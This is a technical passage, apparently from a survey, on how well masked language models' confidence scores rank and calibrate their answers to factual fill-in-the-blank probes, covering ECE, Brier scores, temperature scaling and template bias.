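| Sentence average | 27% | 31% | 15% | 16% |
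| Dropout variance | −28% | −41% | −26% | −19% |

The gap and the template difference separate right answers from wrong ones slightly better than token probability does on T-REx, but worse on ConceptNet, where the rescoring rank is barely better than chance. Token probability is the safest default.

Within T-REx, the result also varies by type of relation. Token probability closes about 83% of the distance for one-to-one relations, 64% for many-to-one and 53% for many-to-many. The accuracies, worked out from the perfect areas, are about 65%, 33% and 21%, respectively, so this comparison is less secure than one between equally easy relations. In many-to-many relations, several right answers may also be sharing the probability.

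### Easy relations and reliable answers

Part of this success comes from ranking easy relations above hard ones. On T-REx as a whole, ranking BERT-base's answers by token probability instead of at random lowers the area from 0.704 to 0.478, an improvement of 0.226. Averaged over the 41 relations taken separately, the area falls from 0.689 to 0.558, an improvement of only 0.131. A system that receives mixed questions benefits from ranking both across and within relations, but someone who asks only about birthplaces gets no help from the fact that BERT is better at capitals.

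The gap score's lead on T-REx also disappears when relations are evaluated separately. Its average area is then 0.566, slightly worse than token probability's 0.558. The gap score does better mainly on easier relations. Average accuracy is 41% on the relations where it does better and 28% on those where token probability does better. For RoBERTa-base, the template difference does better mainly on harder relations, where average accuracy is 23%, compared with 32% on those where token probability does better.

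A model can also give the same few answers repeatedly with high confidence. Among BERT-base's 100 most confident dates of birth, 47 were 1979 and 33 were 1944. Paris and Rome made up 70 of the 100 most confident places of death, and another seven were "infancy" or "office", which fit the phrase "died in" but aren't places.

Yoshikawa and Okazaki argue that the area is less likely than accuracy to reward such guesses. For each T-REx relation, they calculated the share of the model's outputs made up by its five most frequent answers. In BERT-base, this share had a correlation of −0.25 with accuracy and −0.32 with the area computed from token probability, reversed so that higher is better. They also calculated the share of correct answers covered by the same five words, since a skewed answer key makes guessing easier. This second share had a correlation of 0.39 with accuracy and 0.34 with the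 reversed area. All three models show the same pattern for every score except dropout variance, but the differences are small and come from 41 relations.

### Why dropout variance fails

Dropout variance does worse than random for all three models and on all four datasets. The worst possible order puts every wrong answer ahead of every right one and has an area of $(1-a)(1-\ln(1-a))$, or 0.968 for BERT-base. The variance score has an area of 0.886, about 61% of the way from random to that worst case.

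The main reason is that the probabilities of unlikely answers vary little, so these answers count as steady. When thousands of words could fill a blank, even the most likely word may have a very low probability, and such answers are usually wrong.

Probabilities close to 1 also have little room to vary, so the dropout variance should do better where many right answers have very high probabilities. Kamath and colleagues tested both dropout scores on a BERT-base model trained to find answers in a passage. The area was 0.28 for the variance and 0.18 for the mean. The best possible area was 0.096, which implies an accuracy of roughly 60% and an area of about 0.40 for random scores. The variance therefore covered about 40% of the distance from the random area to the best possible one, and the mean covered about 70%.

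A natural fix is to divide the standard deviation by the mean. In the earlier example, the relative variation would be 0.16 for Florence (probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4) and 0.41 for the improbable word (0.03, 0.02 and 0.01), so Florence would correctly count as the steadier answer. Yoshikawa and Okazaki tested only the plain variance, so their result doesn't rule out every score based on variation between passes.

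### Capitals and languages

Two T-REx relations show how much discrimination can differ at similar accuracy. BERT-base gets 62.1% of answers right for "The capital of X is ____" and 65.0% for "X used to communicate in ____". The areas under token probability are 0.121 and 0.278:

| Relation | Accuracy | Random area | Perfect area | Measured area | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.621 | 0.379 | 0.083 | 0.121 | 87% |
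| Language | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.070 | 0.278 | 26% |

For capitals, the ten most confident answers are all right, and each has a probability of at least 0.997. For languages, four of the ten are wrong:

| Person | Expected | BERT-base's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrianus Valerius | Dutch | Latin | 0.61 |
| Muhammad Ali | English | Arabic | 0.56 |
| Ramon Llull | Catalan | Spanish | 0.51 |
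| Lau Kar-leung | Chinese | Cantonese | 0.48 |

The first of these is the most confident answer in the whole relation. The top ten answers have an error rate of 40%, which is no better than the 35% for the whole relation, although ten answers are too few for a precise comparison. The first two errors look like guesses from the person's name, since one name is Latinized and the other is Arabic. The last error is partly a fault in the answer key, because Cantonese is a form of Chinese. Errors this high in the ranking also strongly affect the area, so the 26% may make the rest of the ranking look worse than it is.

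English accounts for 38.6% of the model's answers in this relation but none of its ten most confident answers. This may be because the probability is highest for names strongly associated with one language, whether or not the person used it. Such an association would explain why the name "Muhammad Ali" produces an answer that is both confident and wrong. For capitals, a strong association between a country and a city usually indicates the correct answer.

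### Discarding answers on BEAR

The more recent comparison by Kissling and colleagues includes accuracy-rejection curves, which plot accuracy against the share of answers discarded and hold the same information as risk-coverage curves. They add little about masked models. One set covers the margin and a score that combines five wordings, but only for the two largest models, both causal. In another set, facts are discarded when too few wordings lead to the same answer. The one masked model named in the discussion of this set is XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. Its changes in accuracy and rejection rate differ from the pattern that the other models largely share.

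Using the combined score to discard 10% of the facts raised the accuracy of gemma-7b, a causal model from Google, by 8 percentage points. The model averages 62.4% over single wordings. Even if it had answered every discarded fact wrongly, removing them would raise that to only 69.3%, a gain of 6.9 points. If 62.4% is the right starting point, good ranking alone can't explain the gain, and some of it must come from combining the answers.

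### Whether hidden states contain more

Even if a model's confidence score is imperfect, the model might still have the information needed to recognize its errors. Its hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token, might contain signs of truth that barely affect the probability of the top word. Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) tested this in *Enhancing Fact Retrieval in PLMs through Truthfulness* by training a small helper model on those vectors.

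Their method puts each of the model's $k$ most probable answers into the blank and runs the model on the completed sentence. The helper, a logistic regression, uses the last layer's vector for the final token to classify the sentence as true or false. The system goes through the answers in order of probability and returns the first one whose sentence is classified as true. For training, the true sentences contain the correct answer and the false ones contain the model's answer at rank $k+1$.

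The team trained and tested the helper on different combinations of fact collections. In one of these, WIKI-UNI, all answers are equally common, so favoring common answers gives no advantage. The table gives accuracy before and after adding the helper, and the correlation between answer frequencies in the training and test facts.

| Training facts | Test facts | Correlation | BERT-base | BERT-large |
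|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | LAMA (T-REx) | 0.74 | 29.3% → 39.0% | 31.4% → 40.0% |
| WIKI-UNI | LAMA (T-REx) | −0.03 | 29.3% → 34.2% | 31.4% → 36.3% |
| AutoPrompt | WIKI-UNI | 0.04 | 14.9% → 16.9% | 16.8% → 19.1% |

The helper improves accuracy in every case, so taking the most probable word discards usable information. But the gain for BERT-base is 9.7 points when the training and test answers have similar frequencies, and 4.9 or 2.0 points when they don't. Some of the 9.7-point gain probably comes from learning which answers are common. The training sets differ in other ways too, so the table doesn't show exactly how much of the gain this explains.

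The helper's own accuracy, 81–91% for the BERT models, may also overstate how well it detects truth. Its false training sentences contain answers that the model ranked between 21st and 101st. Many of these may be implausible as well as false, so a classifier could reject them just for being implausible. Youssef and colleagues also report each result at the best value of $k$, which may overstate the gains.

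A stricter test would compare the helper with a classifier trained on the output probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained such a classifier for their passage-reading model, using the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar kinds of questions, the classifier let the system answer 56% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% using the top probability alone. So a method can improve on the top probability without access to hidden states.

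Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared the hidden states of causal models with their output logits. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered yes every time, although only half did. A classifier trained on its hidden states ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no", which required no training, achieved 89%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the classifier's advantage was less than one percentage point. Most of the knowledge that seemed hidden was already in the output logits, and the small model answered yes to everything because its logits were shifted too far towards that answer.

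Results on factual questions may differ from those on logic. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the ability to score every correct answer above every plausible wrong one, so token probabilities can be compared directly with scores from hidden states. According to Villuri and colleagues, it found a relative gap of 40% in favor of hidden states on factual questions, again in causal models. For BERT, the helper's results show that the top probability lacks some useful information, but not whether the rest of the output distribution contains it.

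## How far confidence exceeds accuracy

BERT's top probability ranks right answers above wrong ones fairly well, but it is poorly calibrated. Masked models' confidence far exceeds their accuracy, and the size of the gap depends on the candidate set and on how researchers compute the score.

### Four measures

According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. For $m$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_m$ that hold $n$ answers in total, the usual formula, as printed in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), is

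$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_i)-\text{confidence}(B_i)\bigr|$$

These bins have equal width, for example 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. When a model is very confident, most of its answers can fall in the top bin, leaving other bins with too few to estimate accuracy reliably. The adaptive calibration error (ACE) applies the same formula to bins that each hold the same number of answers.

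Signed overconfidence subtracts accuracy from confidence in each bin and keeps the sign, so unlike an absolute difference, it shows whether confidence is too high (positive) or too low (negative). However, opposite errors cancel when the bins are combined. If half the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 60% of the time, and the other half have 0.2 and are right 50% of the time, the signed value is zero and the ECE is 0.3. The choice of bins doesn't affect the signed value, because the weighted sum is average confidence minus overall accuracy. ECE and ACE are always at least as large as the absolute value of that difference, and they equal it when every bin is off in the same direction.

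The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_j$ and the outcome $y_j$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(c_j-y_j)^2$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.6, and two are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.4, and the Brier score is

$$\frac{2\times 0.4^2 + 8\times 0.6^2}{10} = 0.32$$

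Suppose a model gives each of ten answers a confidence of 0.6, and only two are right. Replacing every 0.6 with 0.2 removes the calibration error and halves the Brier score to 0.16, but a constant score can't rank one answer above another. Giving the two right answers 0.9 and the eight wrong ones 0.1 would separate them perfectly. The calibration error would then be 0.1, worse than the constant's, but the Brier score would be only 0.01.

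An identity explains why the Brier score prefers it. Let $a$ be the overall accuracy and $w_i$ the share of answers in bin $i$, and suppose that all answers in a bin have the same confidence. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_i w_i(\text{conf}_i-\text{acc}_i)^2 \;+\; a(1-a) \;-\; \sum_i w_i(\text{acc}_i-a)^2$$

The first sum penalizes miscalibration, and the last sum rewards discrimination because it grows when some bins are much more accurate than others. A constant guess at $a$ makes both sums zero and leaves $a(1-a)$, so a confidence score beats the constant only if its reward for discrimination is larger than its penalty for miscalibration.

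### Overconfidence at the blank

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, measured signed overconfidence directly at the blank. Their benchmark, BELIEF, defines confidence as the highest probability the model assigns to any token in its vocabulary. The prompts come from MyriadLAMA, an extension of LAMA with 24,643 subject-relation pairs. For each of 41 relations, the team wrote five templates and had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times. Alternative names for the subjects bring the total to about 6.5 million prompts. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of the listed objects or their aliases.

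| Model | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.110 | 0.215 | 0.325 |
| BERT-large | 0.110 | 0.205 | 0.315 |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 0.136 | 0.100 | 0.236 |
| ALBERT-base | 0.036 | 0.165 | 0.201 |
| ALBERT, 223 million parameters | 0.097 | 0.055 | 0.153 |

The last column is the sum of the two before it. BERT-base's average confidence is three times its accuracy. ALBERT-base, a BERT variant made smaller by sharing parameters, has a smaller gap, but its confidence is more than five times its accuracy. When accuracy is this low, two models whose gaps differ by only a few points can differ much more in how misleading their confidence is.

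Some of the paraphrases are stilted, such as "[X] activated their life's beginning in [Y]," so the overconfidence figures cover a mixture of natural and awkward wordings. BERT-large gets 24.5% of answers right with the single templates of LAMA-UHN, the version of LAMA that the new prompts extend, and 11.0% on average over all the new prompts. The figures may therefore overstate the problem for someone who uses one well-chosen template.

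Whole-word masking differs from ordinary BERT training only in how words are hidden. Ordinary training often hides one piece of a split word and leaves the others visible, while whole-word masking hides them all together. This reduces BERT-large's overconfidence by about 0.105, of which 0.079 comes from lower confidence and 0.026 from higher accuracy. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the harder training task. The harder task might also explain the lower confidence, because ordinary training includes many easy blanks for which the model learns to assign probabilities close to 1, and is right to do so. They didn't test this.

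Llama 3 8B, a causal model, was slightly underconfident, with a signed value of −0.058, when its prompt included four solved examples in the same template. The team estimated confidence for causal models by sampling 100 answers and counting how many matched the model's main answer. This method treats variants such as "guitar" and "a guitar" as the same answer, whereas BERT's confidence is the probability of a single token, so the comparison between the two kinds of model is rough.

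### Overconfidence over a list of answers

Kissling and colleagues measured calibration on BEAR, which has fixed lists of answers. They tested eight masked models with 109 to 561 million parameters and 21 causal models with up to 12 billion. Their two simplest scores, the top probability and the margin, use a single template. To compute the ACE, they divided the answers into 20 bins of about 387 each. With bins of that size, random variation alone would give a perfectly calibrated score an error of roughly 0.01 to 0.02.

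| Model | Accuracy | ACE, top probability | ACE, margin | Brier, top probability | Brier, margin | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.1% | 0.454 | 0.295 | 0.367 | 0.276 | 0.148 |
| BERT-large | 19.3% | 0.452 | 0.302 | 0.373 | 0.285 | 0.156 |
| RoBERTa-base | 16.0% | 0.482 | 0.321 | 0.387 | 0.291 | 0.134 |
| RoBERTa-large | 21.1% | 0.441 | 0.291 | 0.367 | 0.278 | 0.166 |
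| XLM-RoBERTa-base | 11.2% | 0.585 | 0.427 | 0.481 | 0.368 | 0.099 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 13.5% | 0.559 | 0.412 | 0.461 | 0.359 | 0.117 |
| ModernBERT-base | 16.8% | 0.462 | 0.303 | 0.372 | 0.279 | 0.140 |
| ModernBERT-large | 22.0% | 0.400 | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.172 |

If BERT-base is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is about 0.63, while only 18% of its answers are right. ModernBERT's newer design makes little difference at the smaller size, where its calibration error is slightly higher than BERT-base's. ModernBERT-large has the lowest calibration error of the eight models, but it also has the highest accuracy. The two multilingual models have the highest calibration error and the lowest accuracy.

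The margin reduces the error by 0.146 to 0.161 in every row, which is why Kissling and colleagues recommend it over the top probability. But the margin is the top probability minus a non-negative number, so it is never higher than the top probability. Lowering an overconfident model's scores tends to improve calibration, whether or not the new scores separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

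The reverse happens on their second test, FACTOR, in which models choose among four continuations of a Wikipedia passage. For Qwen3.5-9B, a causal model that gets 59% right, switching from the top probability to the margin raises the ACE from 0.284 to 0.544. Overconfidence alone can't produce an error of 0.544 at that accuracy, because average confidence would have to exceed 1. The model is mostly underconfident on FACTOR, so lowering its scores further makes the error worse. The margin does better on BEAR mainly because it lowers confidence, which is the correction masked models need.

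### Why the two sets of figures are not comparable

BERT-base's 0.454 on BEAR doesn't mean that it is twice as overconfident as its 0.215 on BELIEF suggests. BELIEF reads a probability from the whole vocabulary at one position, while BEAR rescales sentence scores over a list. An invented example shows how much this can change. At a blank, a model gives three cities probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and spreads the other 0.5 over words that aren't on the list. Three procedures give the same top answer very different levels of confidence:

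| Procedure | Confidence in the top city |
|---|---|
| Probability in the whole vocabulary | 0.30 |
| Probability among the three cities | 0.60 |
| Sentence scores that count the subject–object association twice | 0.82 |

The last row squares the three probabilities before rescaling them, as in the idealized double-counting case described earlier. If the top city is right 30% of the time, the first procedure is calibrated and the last procedure is overconfident by 0.52, although the model and its answers are the same in both.

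BELIEF's figure is signed and averages over a hundred templates per relation, while BEAR's is absolute and comes from one template per relation. The studies also use different facts and different BERT models. BELIEF uses versions that ignore capital letters, and BEAR uses versions that keep them. Together, the two studies support only the direction of the error.

### A constant guess as a baseline

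In a table note, Kissling and colleagues compare Brier scores with 0.25, the score from always stating a confidence of 0.5. That is a lenient standard for a model that is usually wrong. BERT-base gets 18.1% of answers right, so always stating a confidence of 0.181 would score $0.181 \times 0.819 = 0.148$. BERT-base's top probability scores 0.367 and its margin 0.276, both far worse.

None of the eight masked models beats its constant guess with either score. The accuracies in the table are averages over all the templates, so accuracy on the template that produced the confidence scores may differ a little. This difference can't change the result for the masked models, because $a(1-a)$ is at most 0.25 for any accuracy, and all their Brier scores are higher. The lowest is 0.255, for ModernBERT-large with the margin.

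Of the 17 causal models for which the paper gives the same single-template scores, 12 pass the test by beating their constant guess with the margin. All 12 have accuracies above 30%, while the five that fail have accuracies below 25%. Low accuracy makes the test harder because the constant guess has a lower score and there is more room for confidence to be too high.

A score can fail the test and still be informative. By the identity above, BERT-base's margin does worse than the constant guess because its miscalibration exceeds its discrimination by about 0.128. Strong discrimination with very poor calibration could produce the same difference as weak discrimination with somewhat better calibration. On LAMA, the top probability closed over 60% of the distance between random and perfect ranking, which shows that masked models' probabilities can be informative even when their scale is badly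 wrong. The constant guess also has an advantage because knowing $a$ requires a set of marked answers, which could instead be used to correct the model's scale.

### The number of answer options

Calibration error also depends on how many wrong answers are among the options. Kissling and colleagues tested this on BEAR's 14 one-to-one relations, in which each object is the answer for exactly one subject and every question has 60 options. They sampled shorter lists from the 60, always including the right answer, and repeated the sampling three times for each length.

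As the list of options grows, both confidence and accuracy fall. In causal models with fewer than a billion parameters, such as GPT-2 medium, confidence falls faster, so the calibration error shrinks considerably. The error shrinks less in masked models and larger causal models. For BERT-base, accuracy falls faster than confidence at first, so adding options to a very short list makes calibration worse. The error levels off after 15 to 20 options. The paper's general conclusion that more options improve calibration therefore applies mainly to small causal models.

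The softmax may explain why a model whose scores are far apart can lose accuracy on longer lists of options while its confidence hardly changes. Each added option is another chance for a wrong answer to score highest, but it barely lowers confidence when the top score is far ahead. Suppose the top sentence's log-likelihood is 8 units above that of every other option. Each other option then adds $e^{-8}$, or 0.0003, to a denominator in which the top sentence counts as 1, so going from four other options to 54 lowers confidence from 0.999 to 0.98. If the lead is only 2 units, each adds $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, and confidence falls from 0.65 to 0.12.

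The number of answer options also explains much of the difference between tests, so a calibration error reported without it is hard to interpret. The average ACE of causal models was 0.213 on BEAR and 0.475 on FACTOR, which has only four options per question. After cutting BEAR's one-to-one questions to five options, the team found nearly the same relation between accuracy and calibration error on both tests. For example, GPT-2 large had 49.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.33 on BEAR with five options, and OPT-6.7b had 49.3% and 0.323 on FACTOR.

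### Masked and causal models of equal accuracy

More accurate models usually have lower calibration errors on BEAR. Kissling and colleagues find this worrying, because it suggests that calibration improves mainly by getting more answers right, and not by recognizing the wrong ones. It also means that a fair comparison between masked and causal models has to hold accuracy roughly constant. They formed six pairs and compared Brier scores for the margin:

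| Masked model | Accuracy | Brier | Causal model | Accuracy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 16.0% | 0.291 | OPT-125m | 15.6% | 0.186 |
| ModernBERT-base | 16.8% | 0.289 | Gemma 3 270M | 15.5% | 0.224 |
| BERT-base | 18.1% | 0.276 | GPT-2 medium | 18.4% | 0.179 |
| BERT-large | 19.3% | 0.285 | OPT-350m | 19.0% | 0.177 |
| RoBERTa-large | 21.1% | 0.278 | GPT-2 large | 21.5% | 0.163 |
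| ModernBERT-large | 22.0% | 0.262 | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 21.6% | 0.182 |

The paper's main results give slightly lower scores for both models in the two ModernBERT pairs. The causal model scores better in every pair, by 0.065 to 0.115. Still, five of the six causal models also score worse than a constant guess. Only GPT-2 large scores better than the guess, at 0.163 against 0.169.

The pairs differ in more than their training objective. GPT-2 medium has three times as many parameters as BERT-base, and the models learned from different text. Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3.5-0.8B also had instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Zhao and colleagues found that instruction tuning changed Llama 2 7B's score on their signed measure from −0.093 to 0.206. The two pairs with instruction-tuned models have the smallest gaps, so they may understate the effect of the objective.

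Kissling and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to masked models' lack of a true sentence likelihood, which can lead to double counting. This fits the consistent direction of the results and would explain why a newer model like ModernBERT has the same problem. But it can't be the whole explanation for overconfidence in masked models, because BERT-base is still overconfident by 0.215 on BELIEF, which doesn't use sentence scores. A direct test would take BEAR questions with single-token answers and score the same options in two ways, once at the blank and once over the whole sentence. The difference would measure how much overconfidence the sentence score adds.

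### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion language models write an answer by starting from a row of mask tokens and filling them in over many passes, using context from both sides. In *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) compared two of them with causal models of similar size on 200 trivia questions from TriviaQA. LLaDA-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.814, against 0.292 for Llama 3 8B, and Dream-7B had an ECE of 0.740, against 0.535 for Qwen2.5-7B.

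The diffusion models LLaDA and Dream differ in accuracy from the models they are paired with, Llama 3 and Qwen. LLaDA was right 18.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.999, while Llama 3 was right 54.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.837. Their calibration errors differ by 0.522, of which 0.360 comes from LLaDA's lower accuracy and 0.162 from its higher confidence. The diffusion models' confidence was not clearly worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. LLaDA had an AUC of 0.617 and Llama 3 had 0.627, while Dream's 0.707 was slightly above Qwen's 0.681.

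The definition of confidence could also favor the causal models. For the diffusion models, Yadav and colleagues took the highest probability at each position in one pass over the finished answer and computed the geometric mean. A single pass can't hide every token in turn, so the model may give a token a high probability partly because that token is already visible. They also tried using the probability each token had when the model filled it in. Averaged over TriviaQA and two tests of mathematics and science, this reduced LLaDA's ECE from 0.433 to 0.385. Llama 3's was 0.187, so the choice of score explains only a small part of the gap.

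In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) note that diffusion language models generally lack a computable exact likelihood, so their probabilities are unreliable estimates for whole sequences. This agrees with the explanation offered for BERT on BEAR, but neither study isolates the missing likelihood as the cause.

### What temperature scaling can repair

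The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling. It divides every logit or sentence score $u_i$ by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes choosing the $T$ that gives the right answers the highest total log probability on a separate set of labeled examples. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead chose the $T$ with the lowest ECE on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and kept another 1,000 for its main experiments.

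If two sentences have total log-probabilities of −20 and −22, confidence in the first is 88% at $T=1$, 73% at $T=2$ and 55% at $T=10$. If both sentences have ten tokens, averaging over tokens also gives 55%, as shown earlier. Averaging is thus a form of temperature scaling in which sentence length sets the temperature, regardless of how often the model is right. This helps explain why averaging left accurate models underconfident on BEAR. In the idealized case of double counting, a temperature of 2 is exactly right because it turns the exaggerated ratio of 49:9 back into 7:3.

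Dividing by $T$ never changes the order of the options within a question, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* adds that the order of confidence values across questions, and therefore the AUC, is also unaffected. That is guaranteed when every question has two options, but not when there are more. Take two questions with four options each:

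| Question | Probabilities at $T=1$ | Top probability at $T=1$ | Top probability at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.38, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.64, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The second answer ranks higher before scaling and lower afterwards, because flattening the distribution moves more probability to many unlikely alternatives than to one likely alternative. The gap between the logarithms of the top two probabilities avoids this problem, because scaling divides every gap by the same $T$ and so keeps the order across questions.

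Such changes in ranking can be useful. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that one fitted temperature improved both calibration and discrimination. Its confidence scores come from sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, so the temperature acts on individual tokens before the grouping. The result may not hold for filling a single blank, because if right and wrong answers have similar distributions, changing the temperature won't separate them.

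Early studies made calibration look like a modest problem. According to the survey cited above, Desai and Durrett found that BERT and RoBERTa were well calibrated after fine-tuning, and that temperature scaling helped where they weren't. Fine-tuning trains the model on labeled examples of the task, so the loss rewards a probability that matches the chance of the label being right. A model filling in a factual blank was instead trained to match the words of ordinary text. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang, Araki and colleagues studied T5, a model that reads a question and writes out an answer. They found that both further fine-tuning and corrections applied after training could improve calibration without reducing accuracy.

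Kissling and colleagues measured the softmax scores without fitting a temperature, so their errors show how misleading the raw scores are, not how much error would remain after a simple correction. A single temperature would probably leave some, because it works well only if the model is overconfident to a similar degree everywhere. In Yoshikawa and Okazaki's results for "X used to communicate in ____", BERT-base got 65% of the answers right, but its highest probability for any of them was 0.61, so it was underconfident on that relation. A temperature above 1, fitted to correct overconfidence on other relations, would lower these probabilities further. Fitting one temperature per relation would avoid this, but it requires marked answers for every relation, and if there are few of them, the fitted temperatures may not work for new facts.

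## What the template predicts before it sees the subject

Part of an answer's probability comes from the subject of the sentence, and part comes from the template, which would favor certain answers for any subject. Rescaling the model's confidence doesn't separate the two, but querying the model with the template and no subject measures the template's part.

### Asking the question without a subject

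The researcher takes an ordinary template, such as "X is affiliated with the ____ religion," replaces X with a meaningless token, usually a second mask token, and reads the probabilities at the answer blank. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, restricted the candidates to words of the right type and found that BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90%.

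The sentence names no subject, whether a person, group or country, yet the answer looks confident by any of the scores described earlier. Its probability is 0.9, so no other religion can have more than 0.1, and the gap between the logarithms of the top two probabilities is at least 2.2.

The template's preference for certain answers can persist when a subject is present. With "Albanians" or "Afghanistan" as the subject, BERT-base still predicts "Christian", although the expected answers are "Muslim" and "Islam". It also predicts that Vladislav Tretiak is a midfielder and Tuukka Rask is a forward, although both are ice hockey goaltenders. A confidence threshold may miss such errors because the template can give the wrong answer a high probability.

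The choice of meaningless token affects the result. A single mask stands for one token, so it could stand for "He" or "It", but the subjects' names in LAMA average 3.7 tokens. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses as many masks as the name has tokens. Zhao and colleagues average the distributions for "N/A", a question mark and an empty string. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their single mask may not give the best estimate.

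### Two measures of template bias

Xu and colleagues measure bias as the distance between the subject-free distribution $P$ and the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every candidate the same probability. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, $M = (P+U)/2$:

$$\text{JS}(P,U) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c U(c)\log\frac{U(c)}{M(c)}$$

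Zhao and colleagues use entropy instead. For $K$ candidates, their bias level is

$$1 - \frac{H(P)}{\log_2 K}$$

The bias level and the Jensen–Shannon divergence from uniform are both zero when a template gives every candidate the same probability. Suppose a template gives four religions probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The entropy is 0.62 bits out of a possible 2, so the bias level is 1 − 0.62/2 = 0.69, and the divergence is 0.35 bits. If the template gave one religion all the probability, the bias level would be 1 for any number of candidates, but the divergence would be 0.55 bits with four candidates and 0.96 with a hundred. The divergence is therefore harder to compare across relations with different numbers of candidates.

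On LAMA's 41 relations, Xu and colleagues found substantial bias for every kind of prompt and model they tried. With prompts in ordinary English, BERT-large was more biased than BERT-base. Wording can also make a large difference. For the relation "instance of", Zhao and colleagues report that the probability of "science" without a subject averages 8.3% over all their templates but is 52.8% for "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements."

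### Similar answers to different questions

A skewed subject-free distribution would matter little if the subject's name usually overrode it. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* by keeping the templates and changing the facts. Their dataset, WIKI-UNI, uses the same 41 relations as LAMA but makes the answers within each relation equally common. For each relation, they sampled up to 50,000 Wikidata facts with single-token answers and counted how often each answer occurred. They then dropped answers rarer than the median and cut the others down to the median count, leaving about 70,000 facts in total.

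If BERT-large's answers depended mainly on the facts, they should have been much more evenly spread on WIKI-UNI. They were only slightly more so:

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common right answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Facts covered by the model's five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

In more than half of the relations, the model's answer frequencies on the two datasets correlated above 0.8. The distribution it predicted from the template without a subject also correlated above 0.6 with its answers on WIKI-UNI in more than half of the relations. Cao and colleagues describe this process as guided guessing, in which the template determines the initial probabilities and the subject adjusts them moderately.

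Accuracy may also have fallen because WIKI-UNI includes more obscure subjects. LAMA's facts come with matching Wikipedia text, which BERT trained on, while WIKI-UNI's facts are a sample from Wikidata. But obscurity alone wouldn't explain why the same few answers dominate on both datasets.

Cao and colleagues also argue that "better" prompts are mostly ones whose subject-free distribution happens to match the answers in the test set. They measured the mismatch between this distribution and LAMA's answer frequencies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. Prompts mined from text had a lower mismatch than manual prompts (10.4 versus 12.3) and higher accuracy (39.5% versus 30.4%). For the relation about where someone worked, replacing "X used to work in Y" with "X was born in Y" raised accuracy from 11.0% to 40.3%, even though the new template expresses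 a different relation.

In some of the other examples, one prompt scores higher because it calls for the right kind of word. On nationality, "X is Y citizen" scored 0% and "X returned to Y" scored 43.6%. The first template calls for an adjective like "Norwegian", but the answer key lists countries. A template that calls for the right kind of word will also have a lower KL divergence, so a lower divergence doesn't by itself show that a prompt exploits the test set's most common answers.

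### Why tuned prompts can carry more bias

Some prompts are tuned automatically on sample facts. AutoPrompt searches for the tokens that make the right answers most probable, and the results are often gibberish, such as "[X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing [MASK]" for nationality. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) introduced OptiPrompt, which replaces the template's words with learned vectors that needn't correspond to any word. The language model stays fixed. With BERT-base, accuracy on LAMA was 31.1% for manual prompts, 42.2% for AutoPrompt and 48.6% for OptiPrompt.

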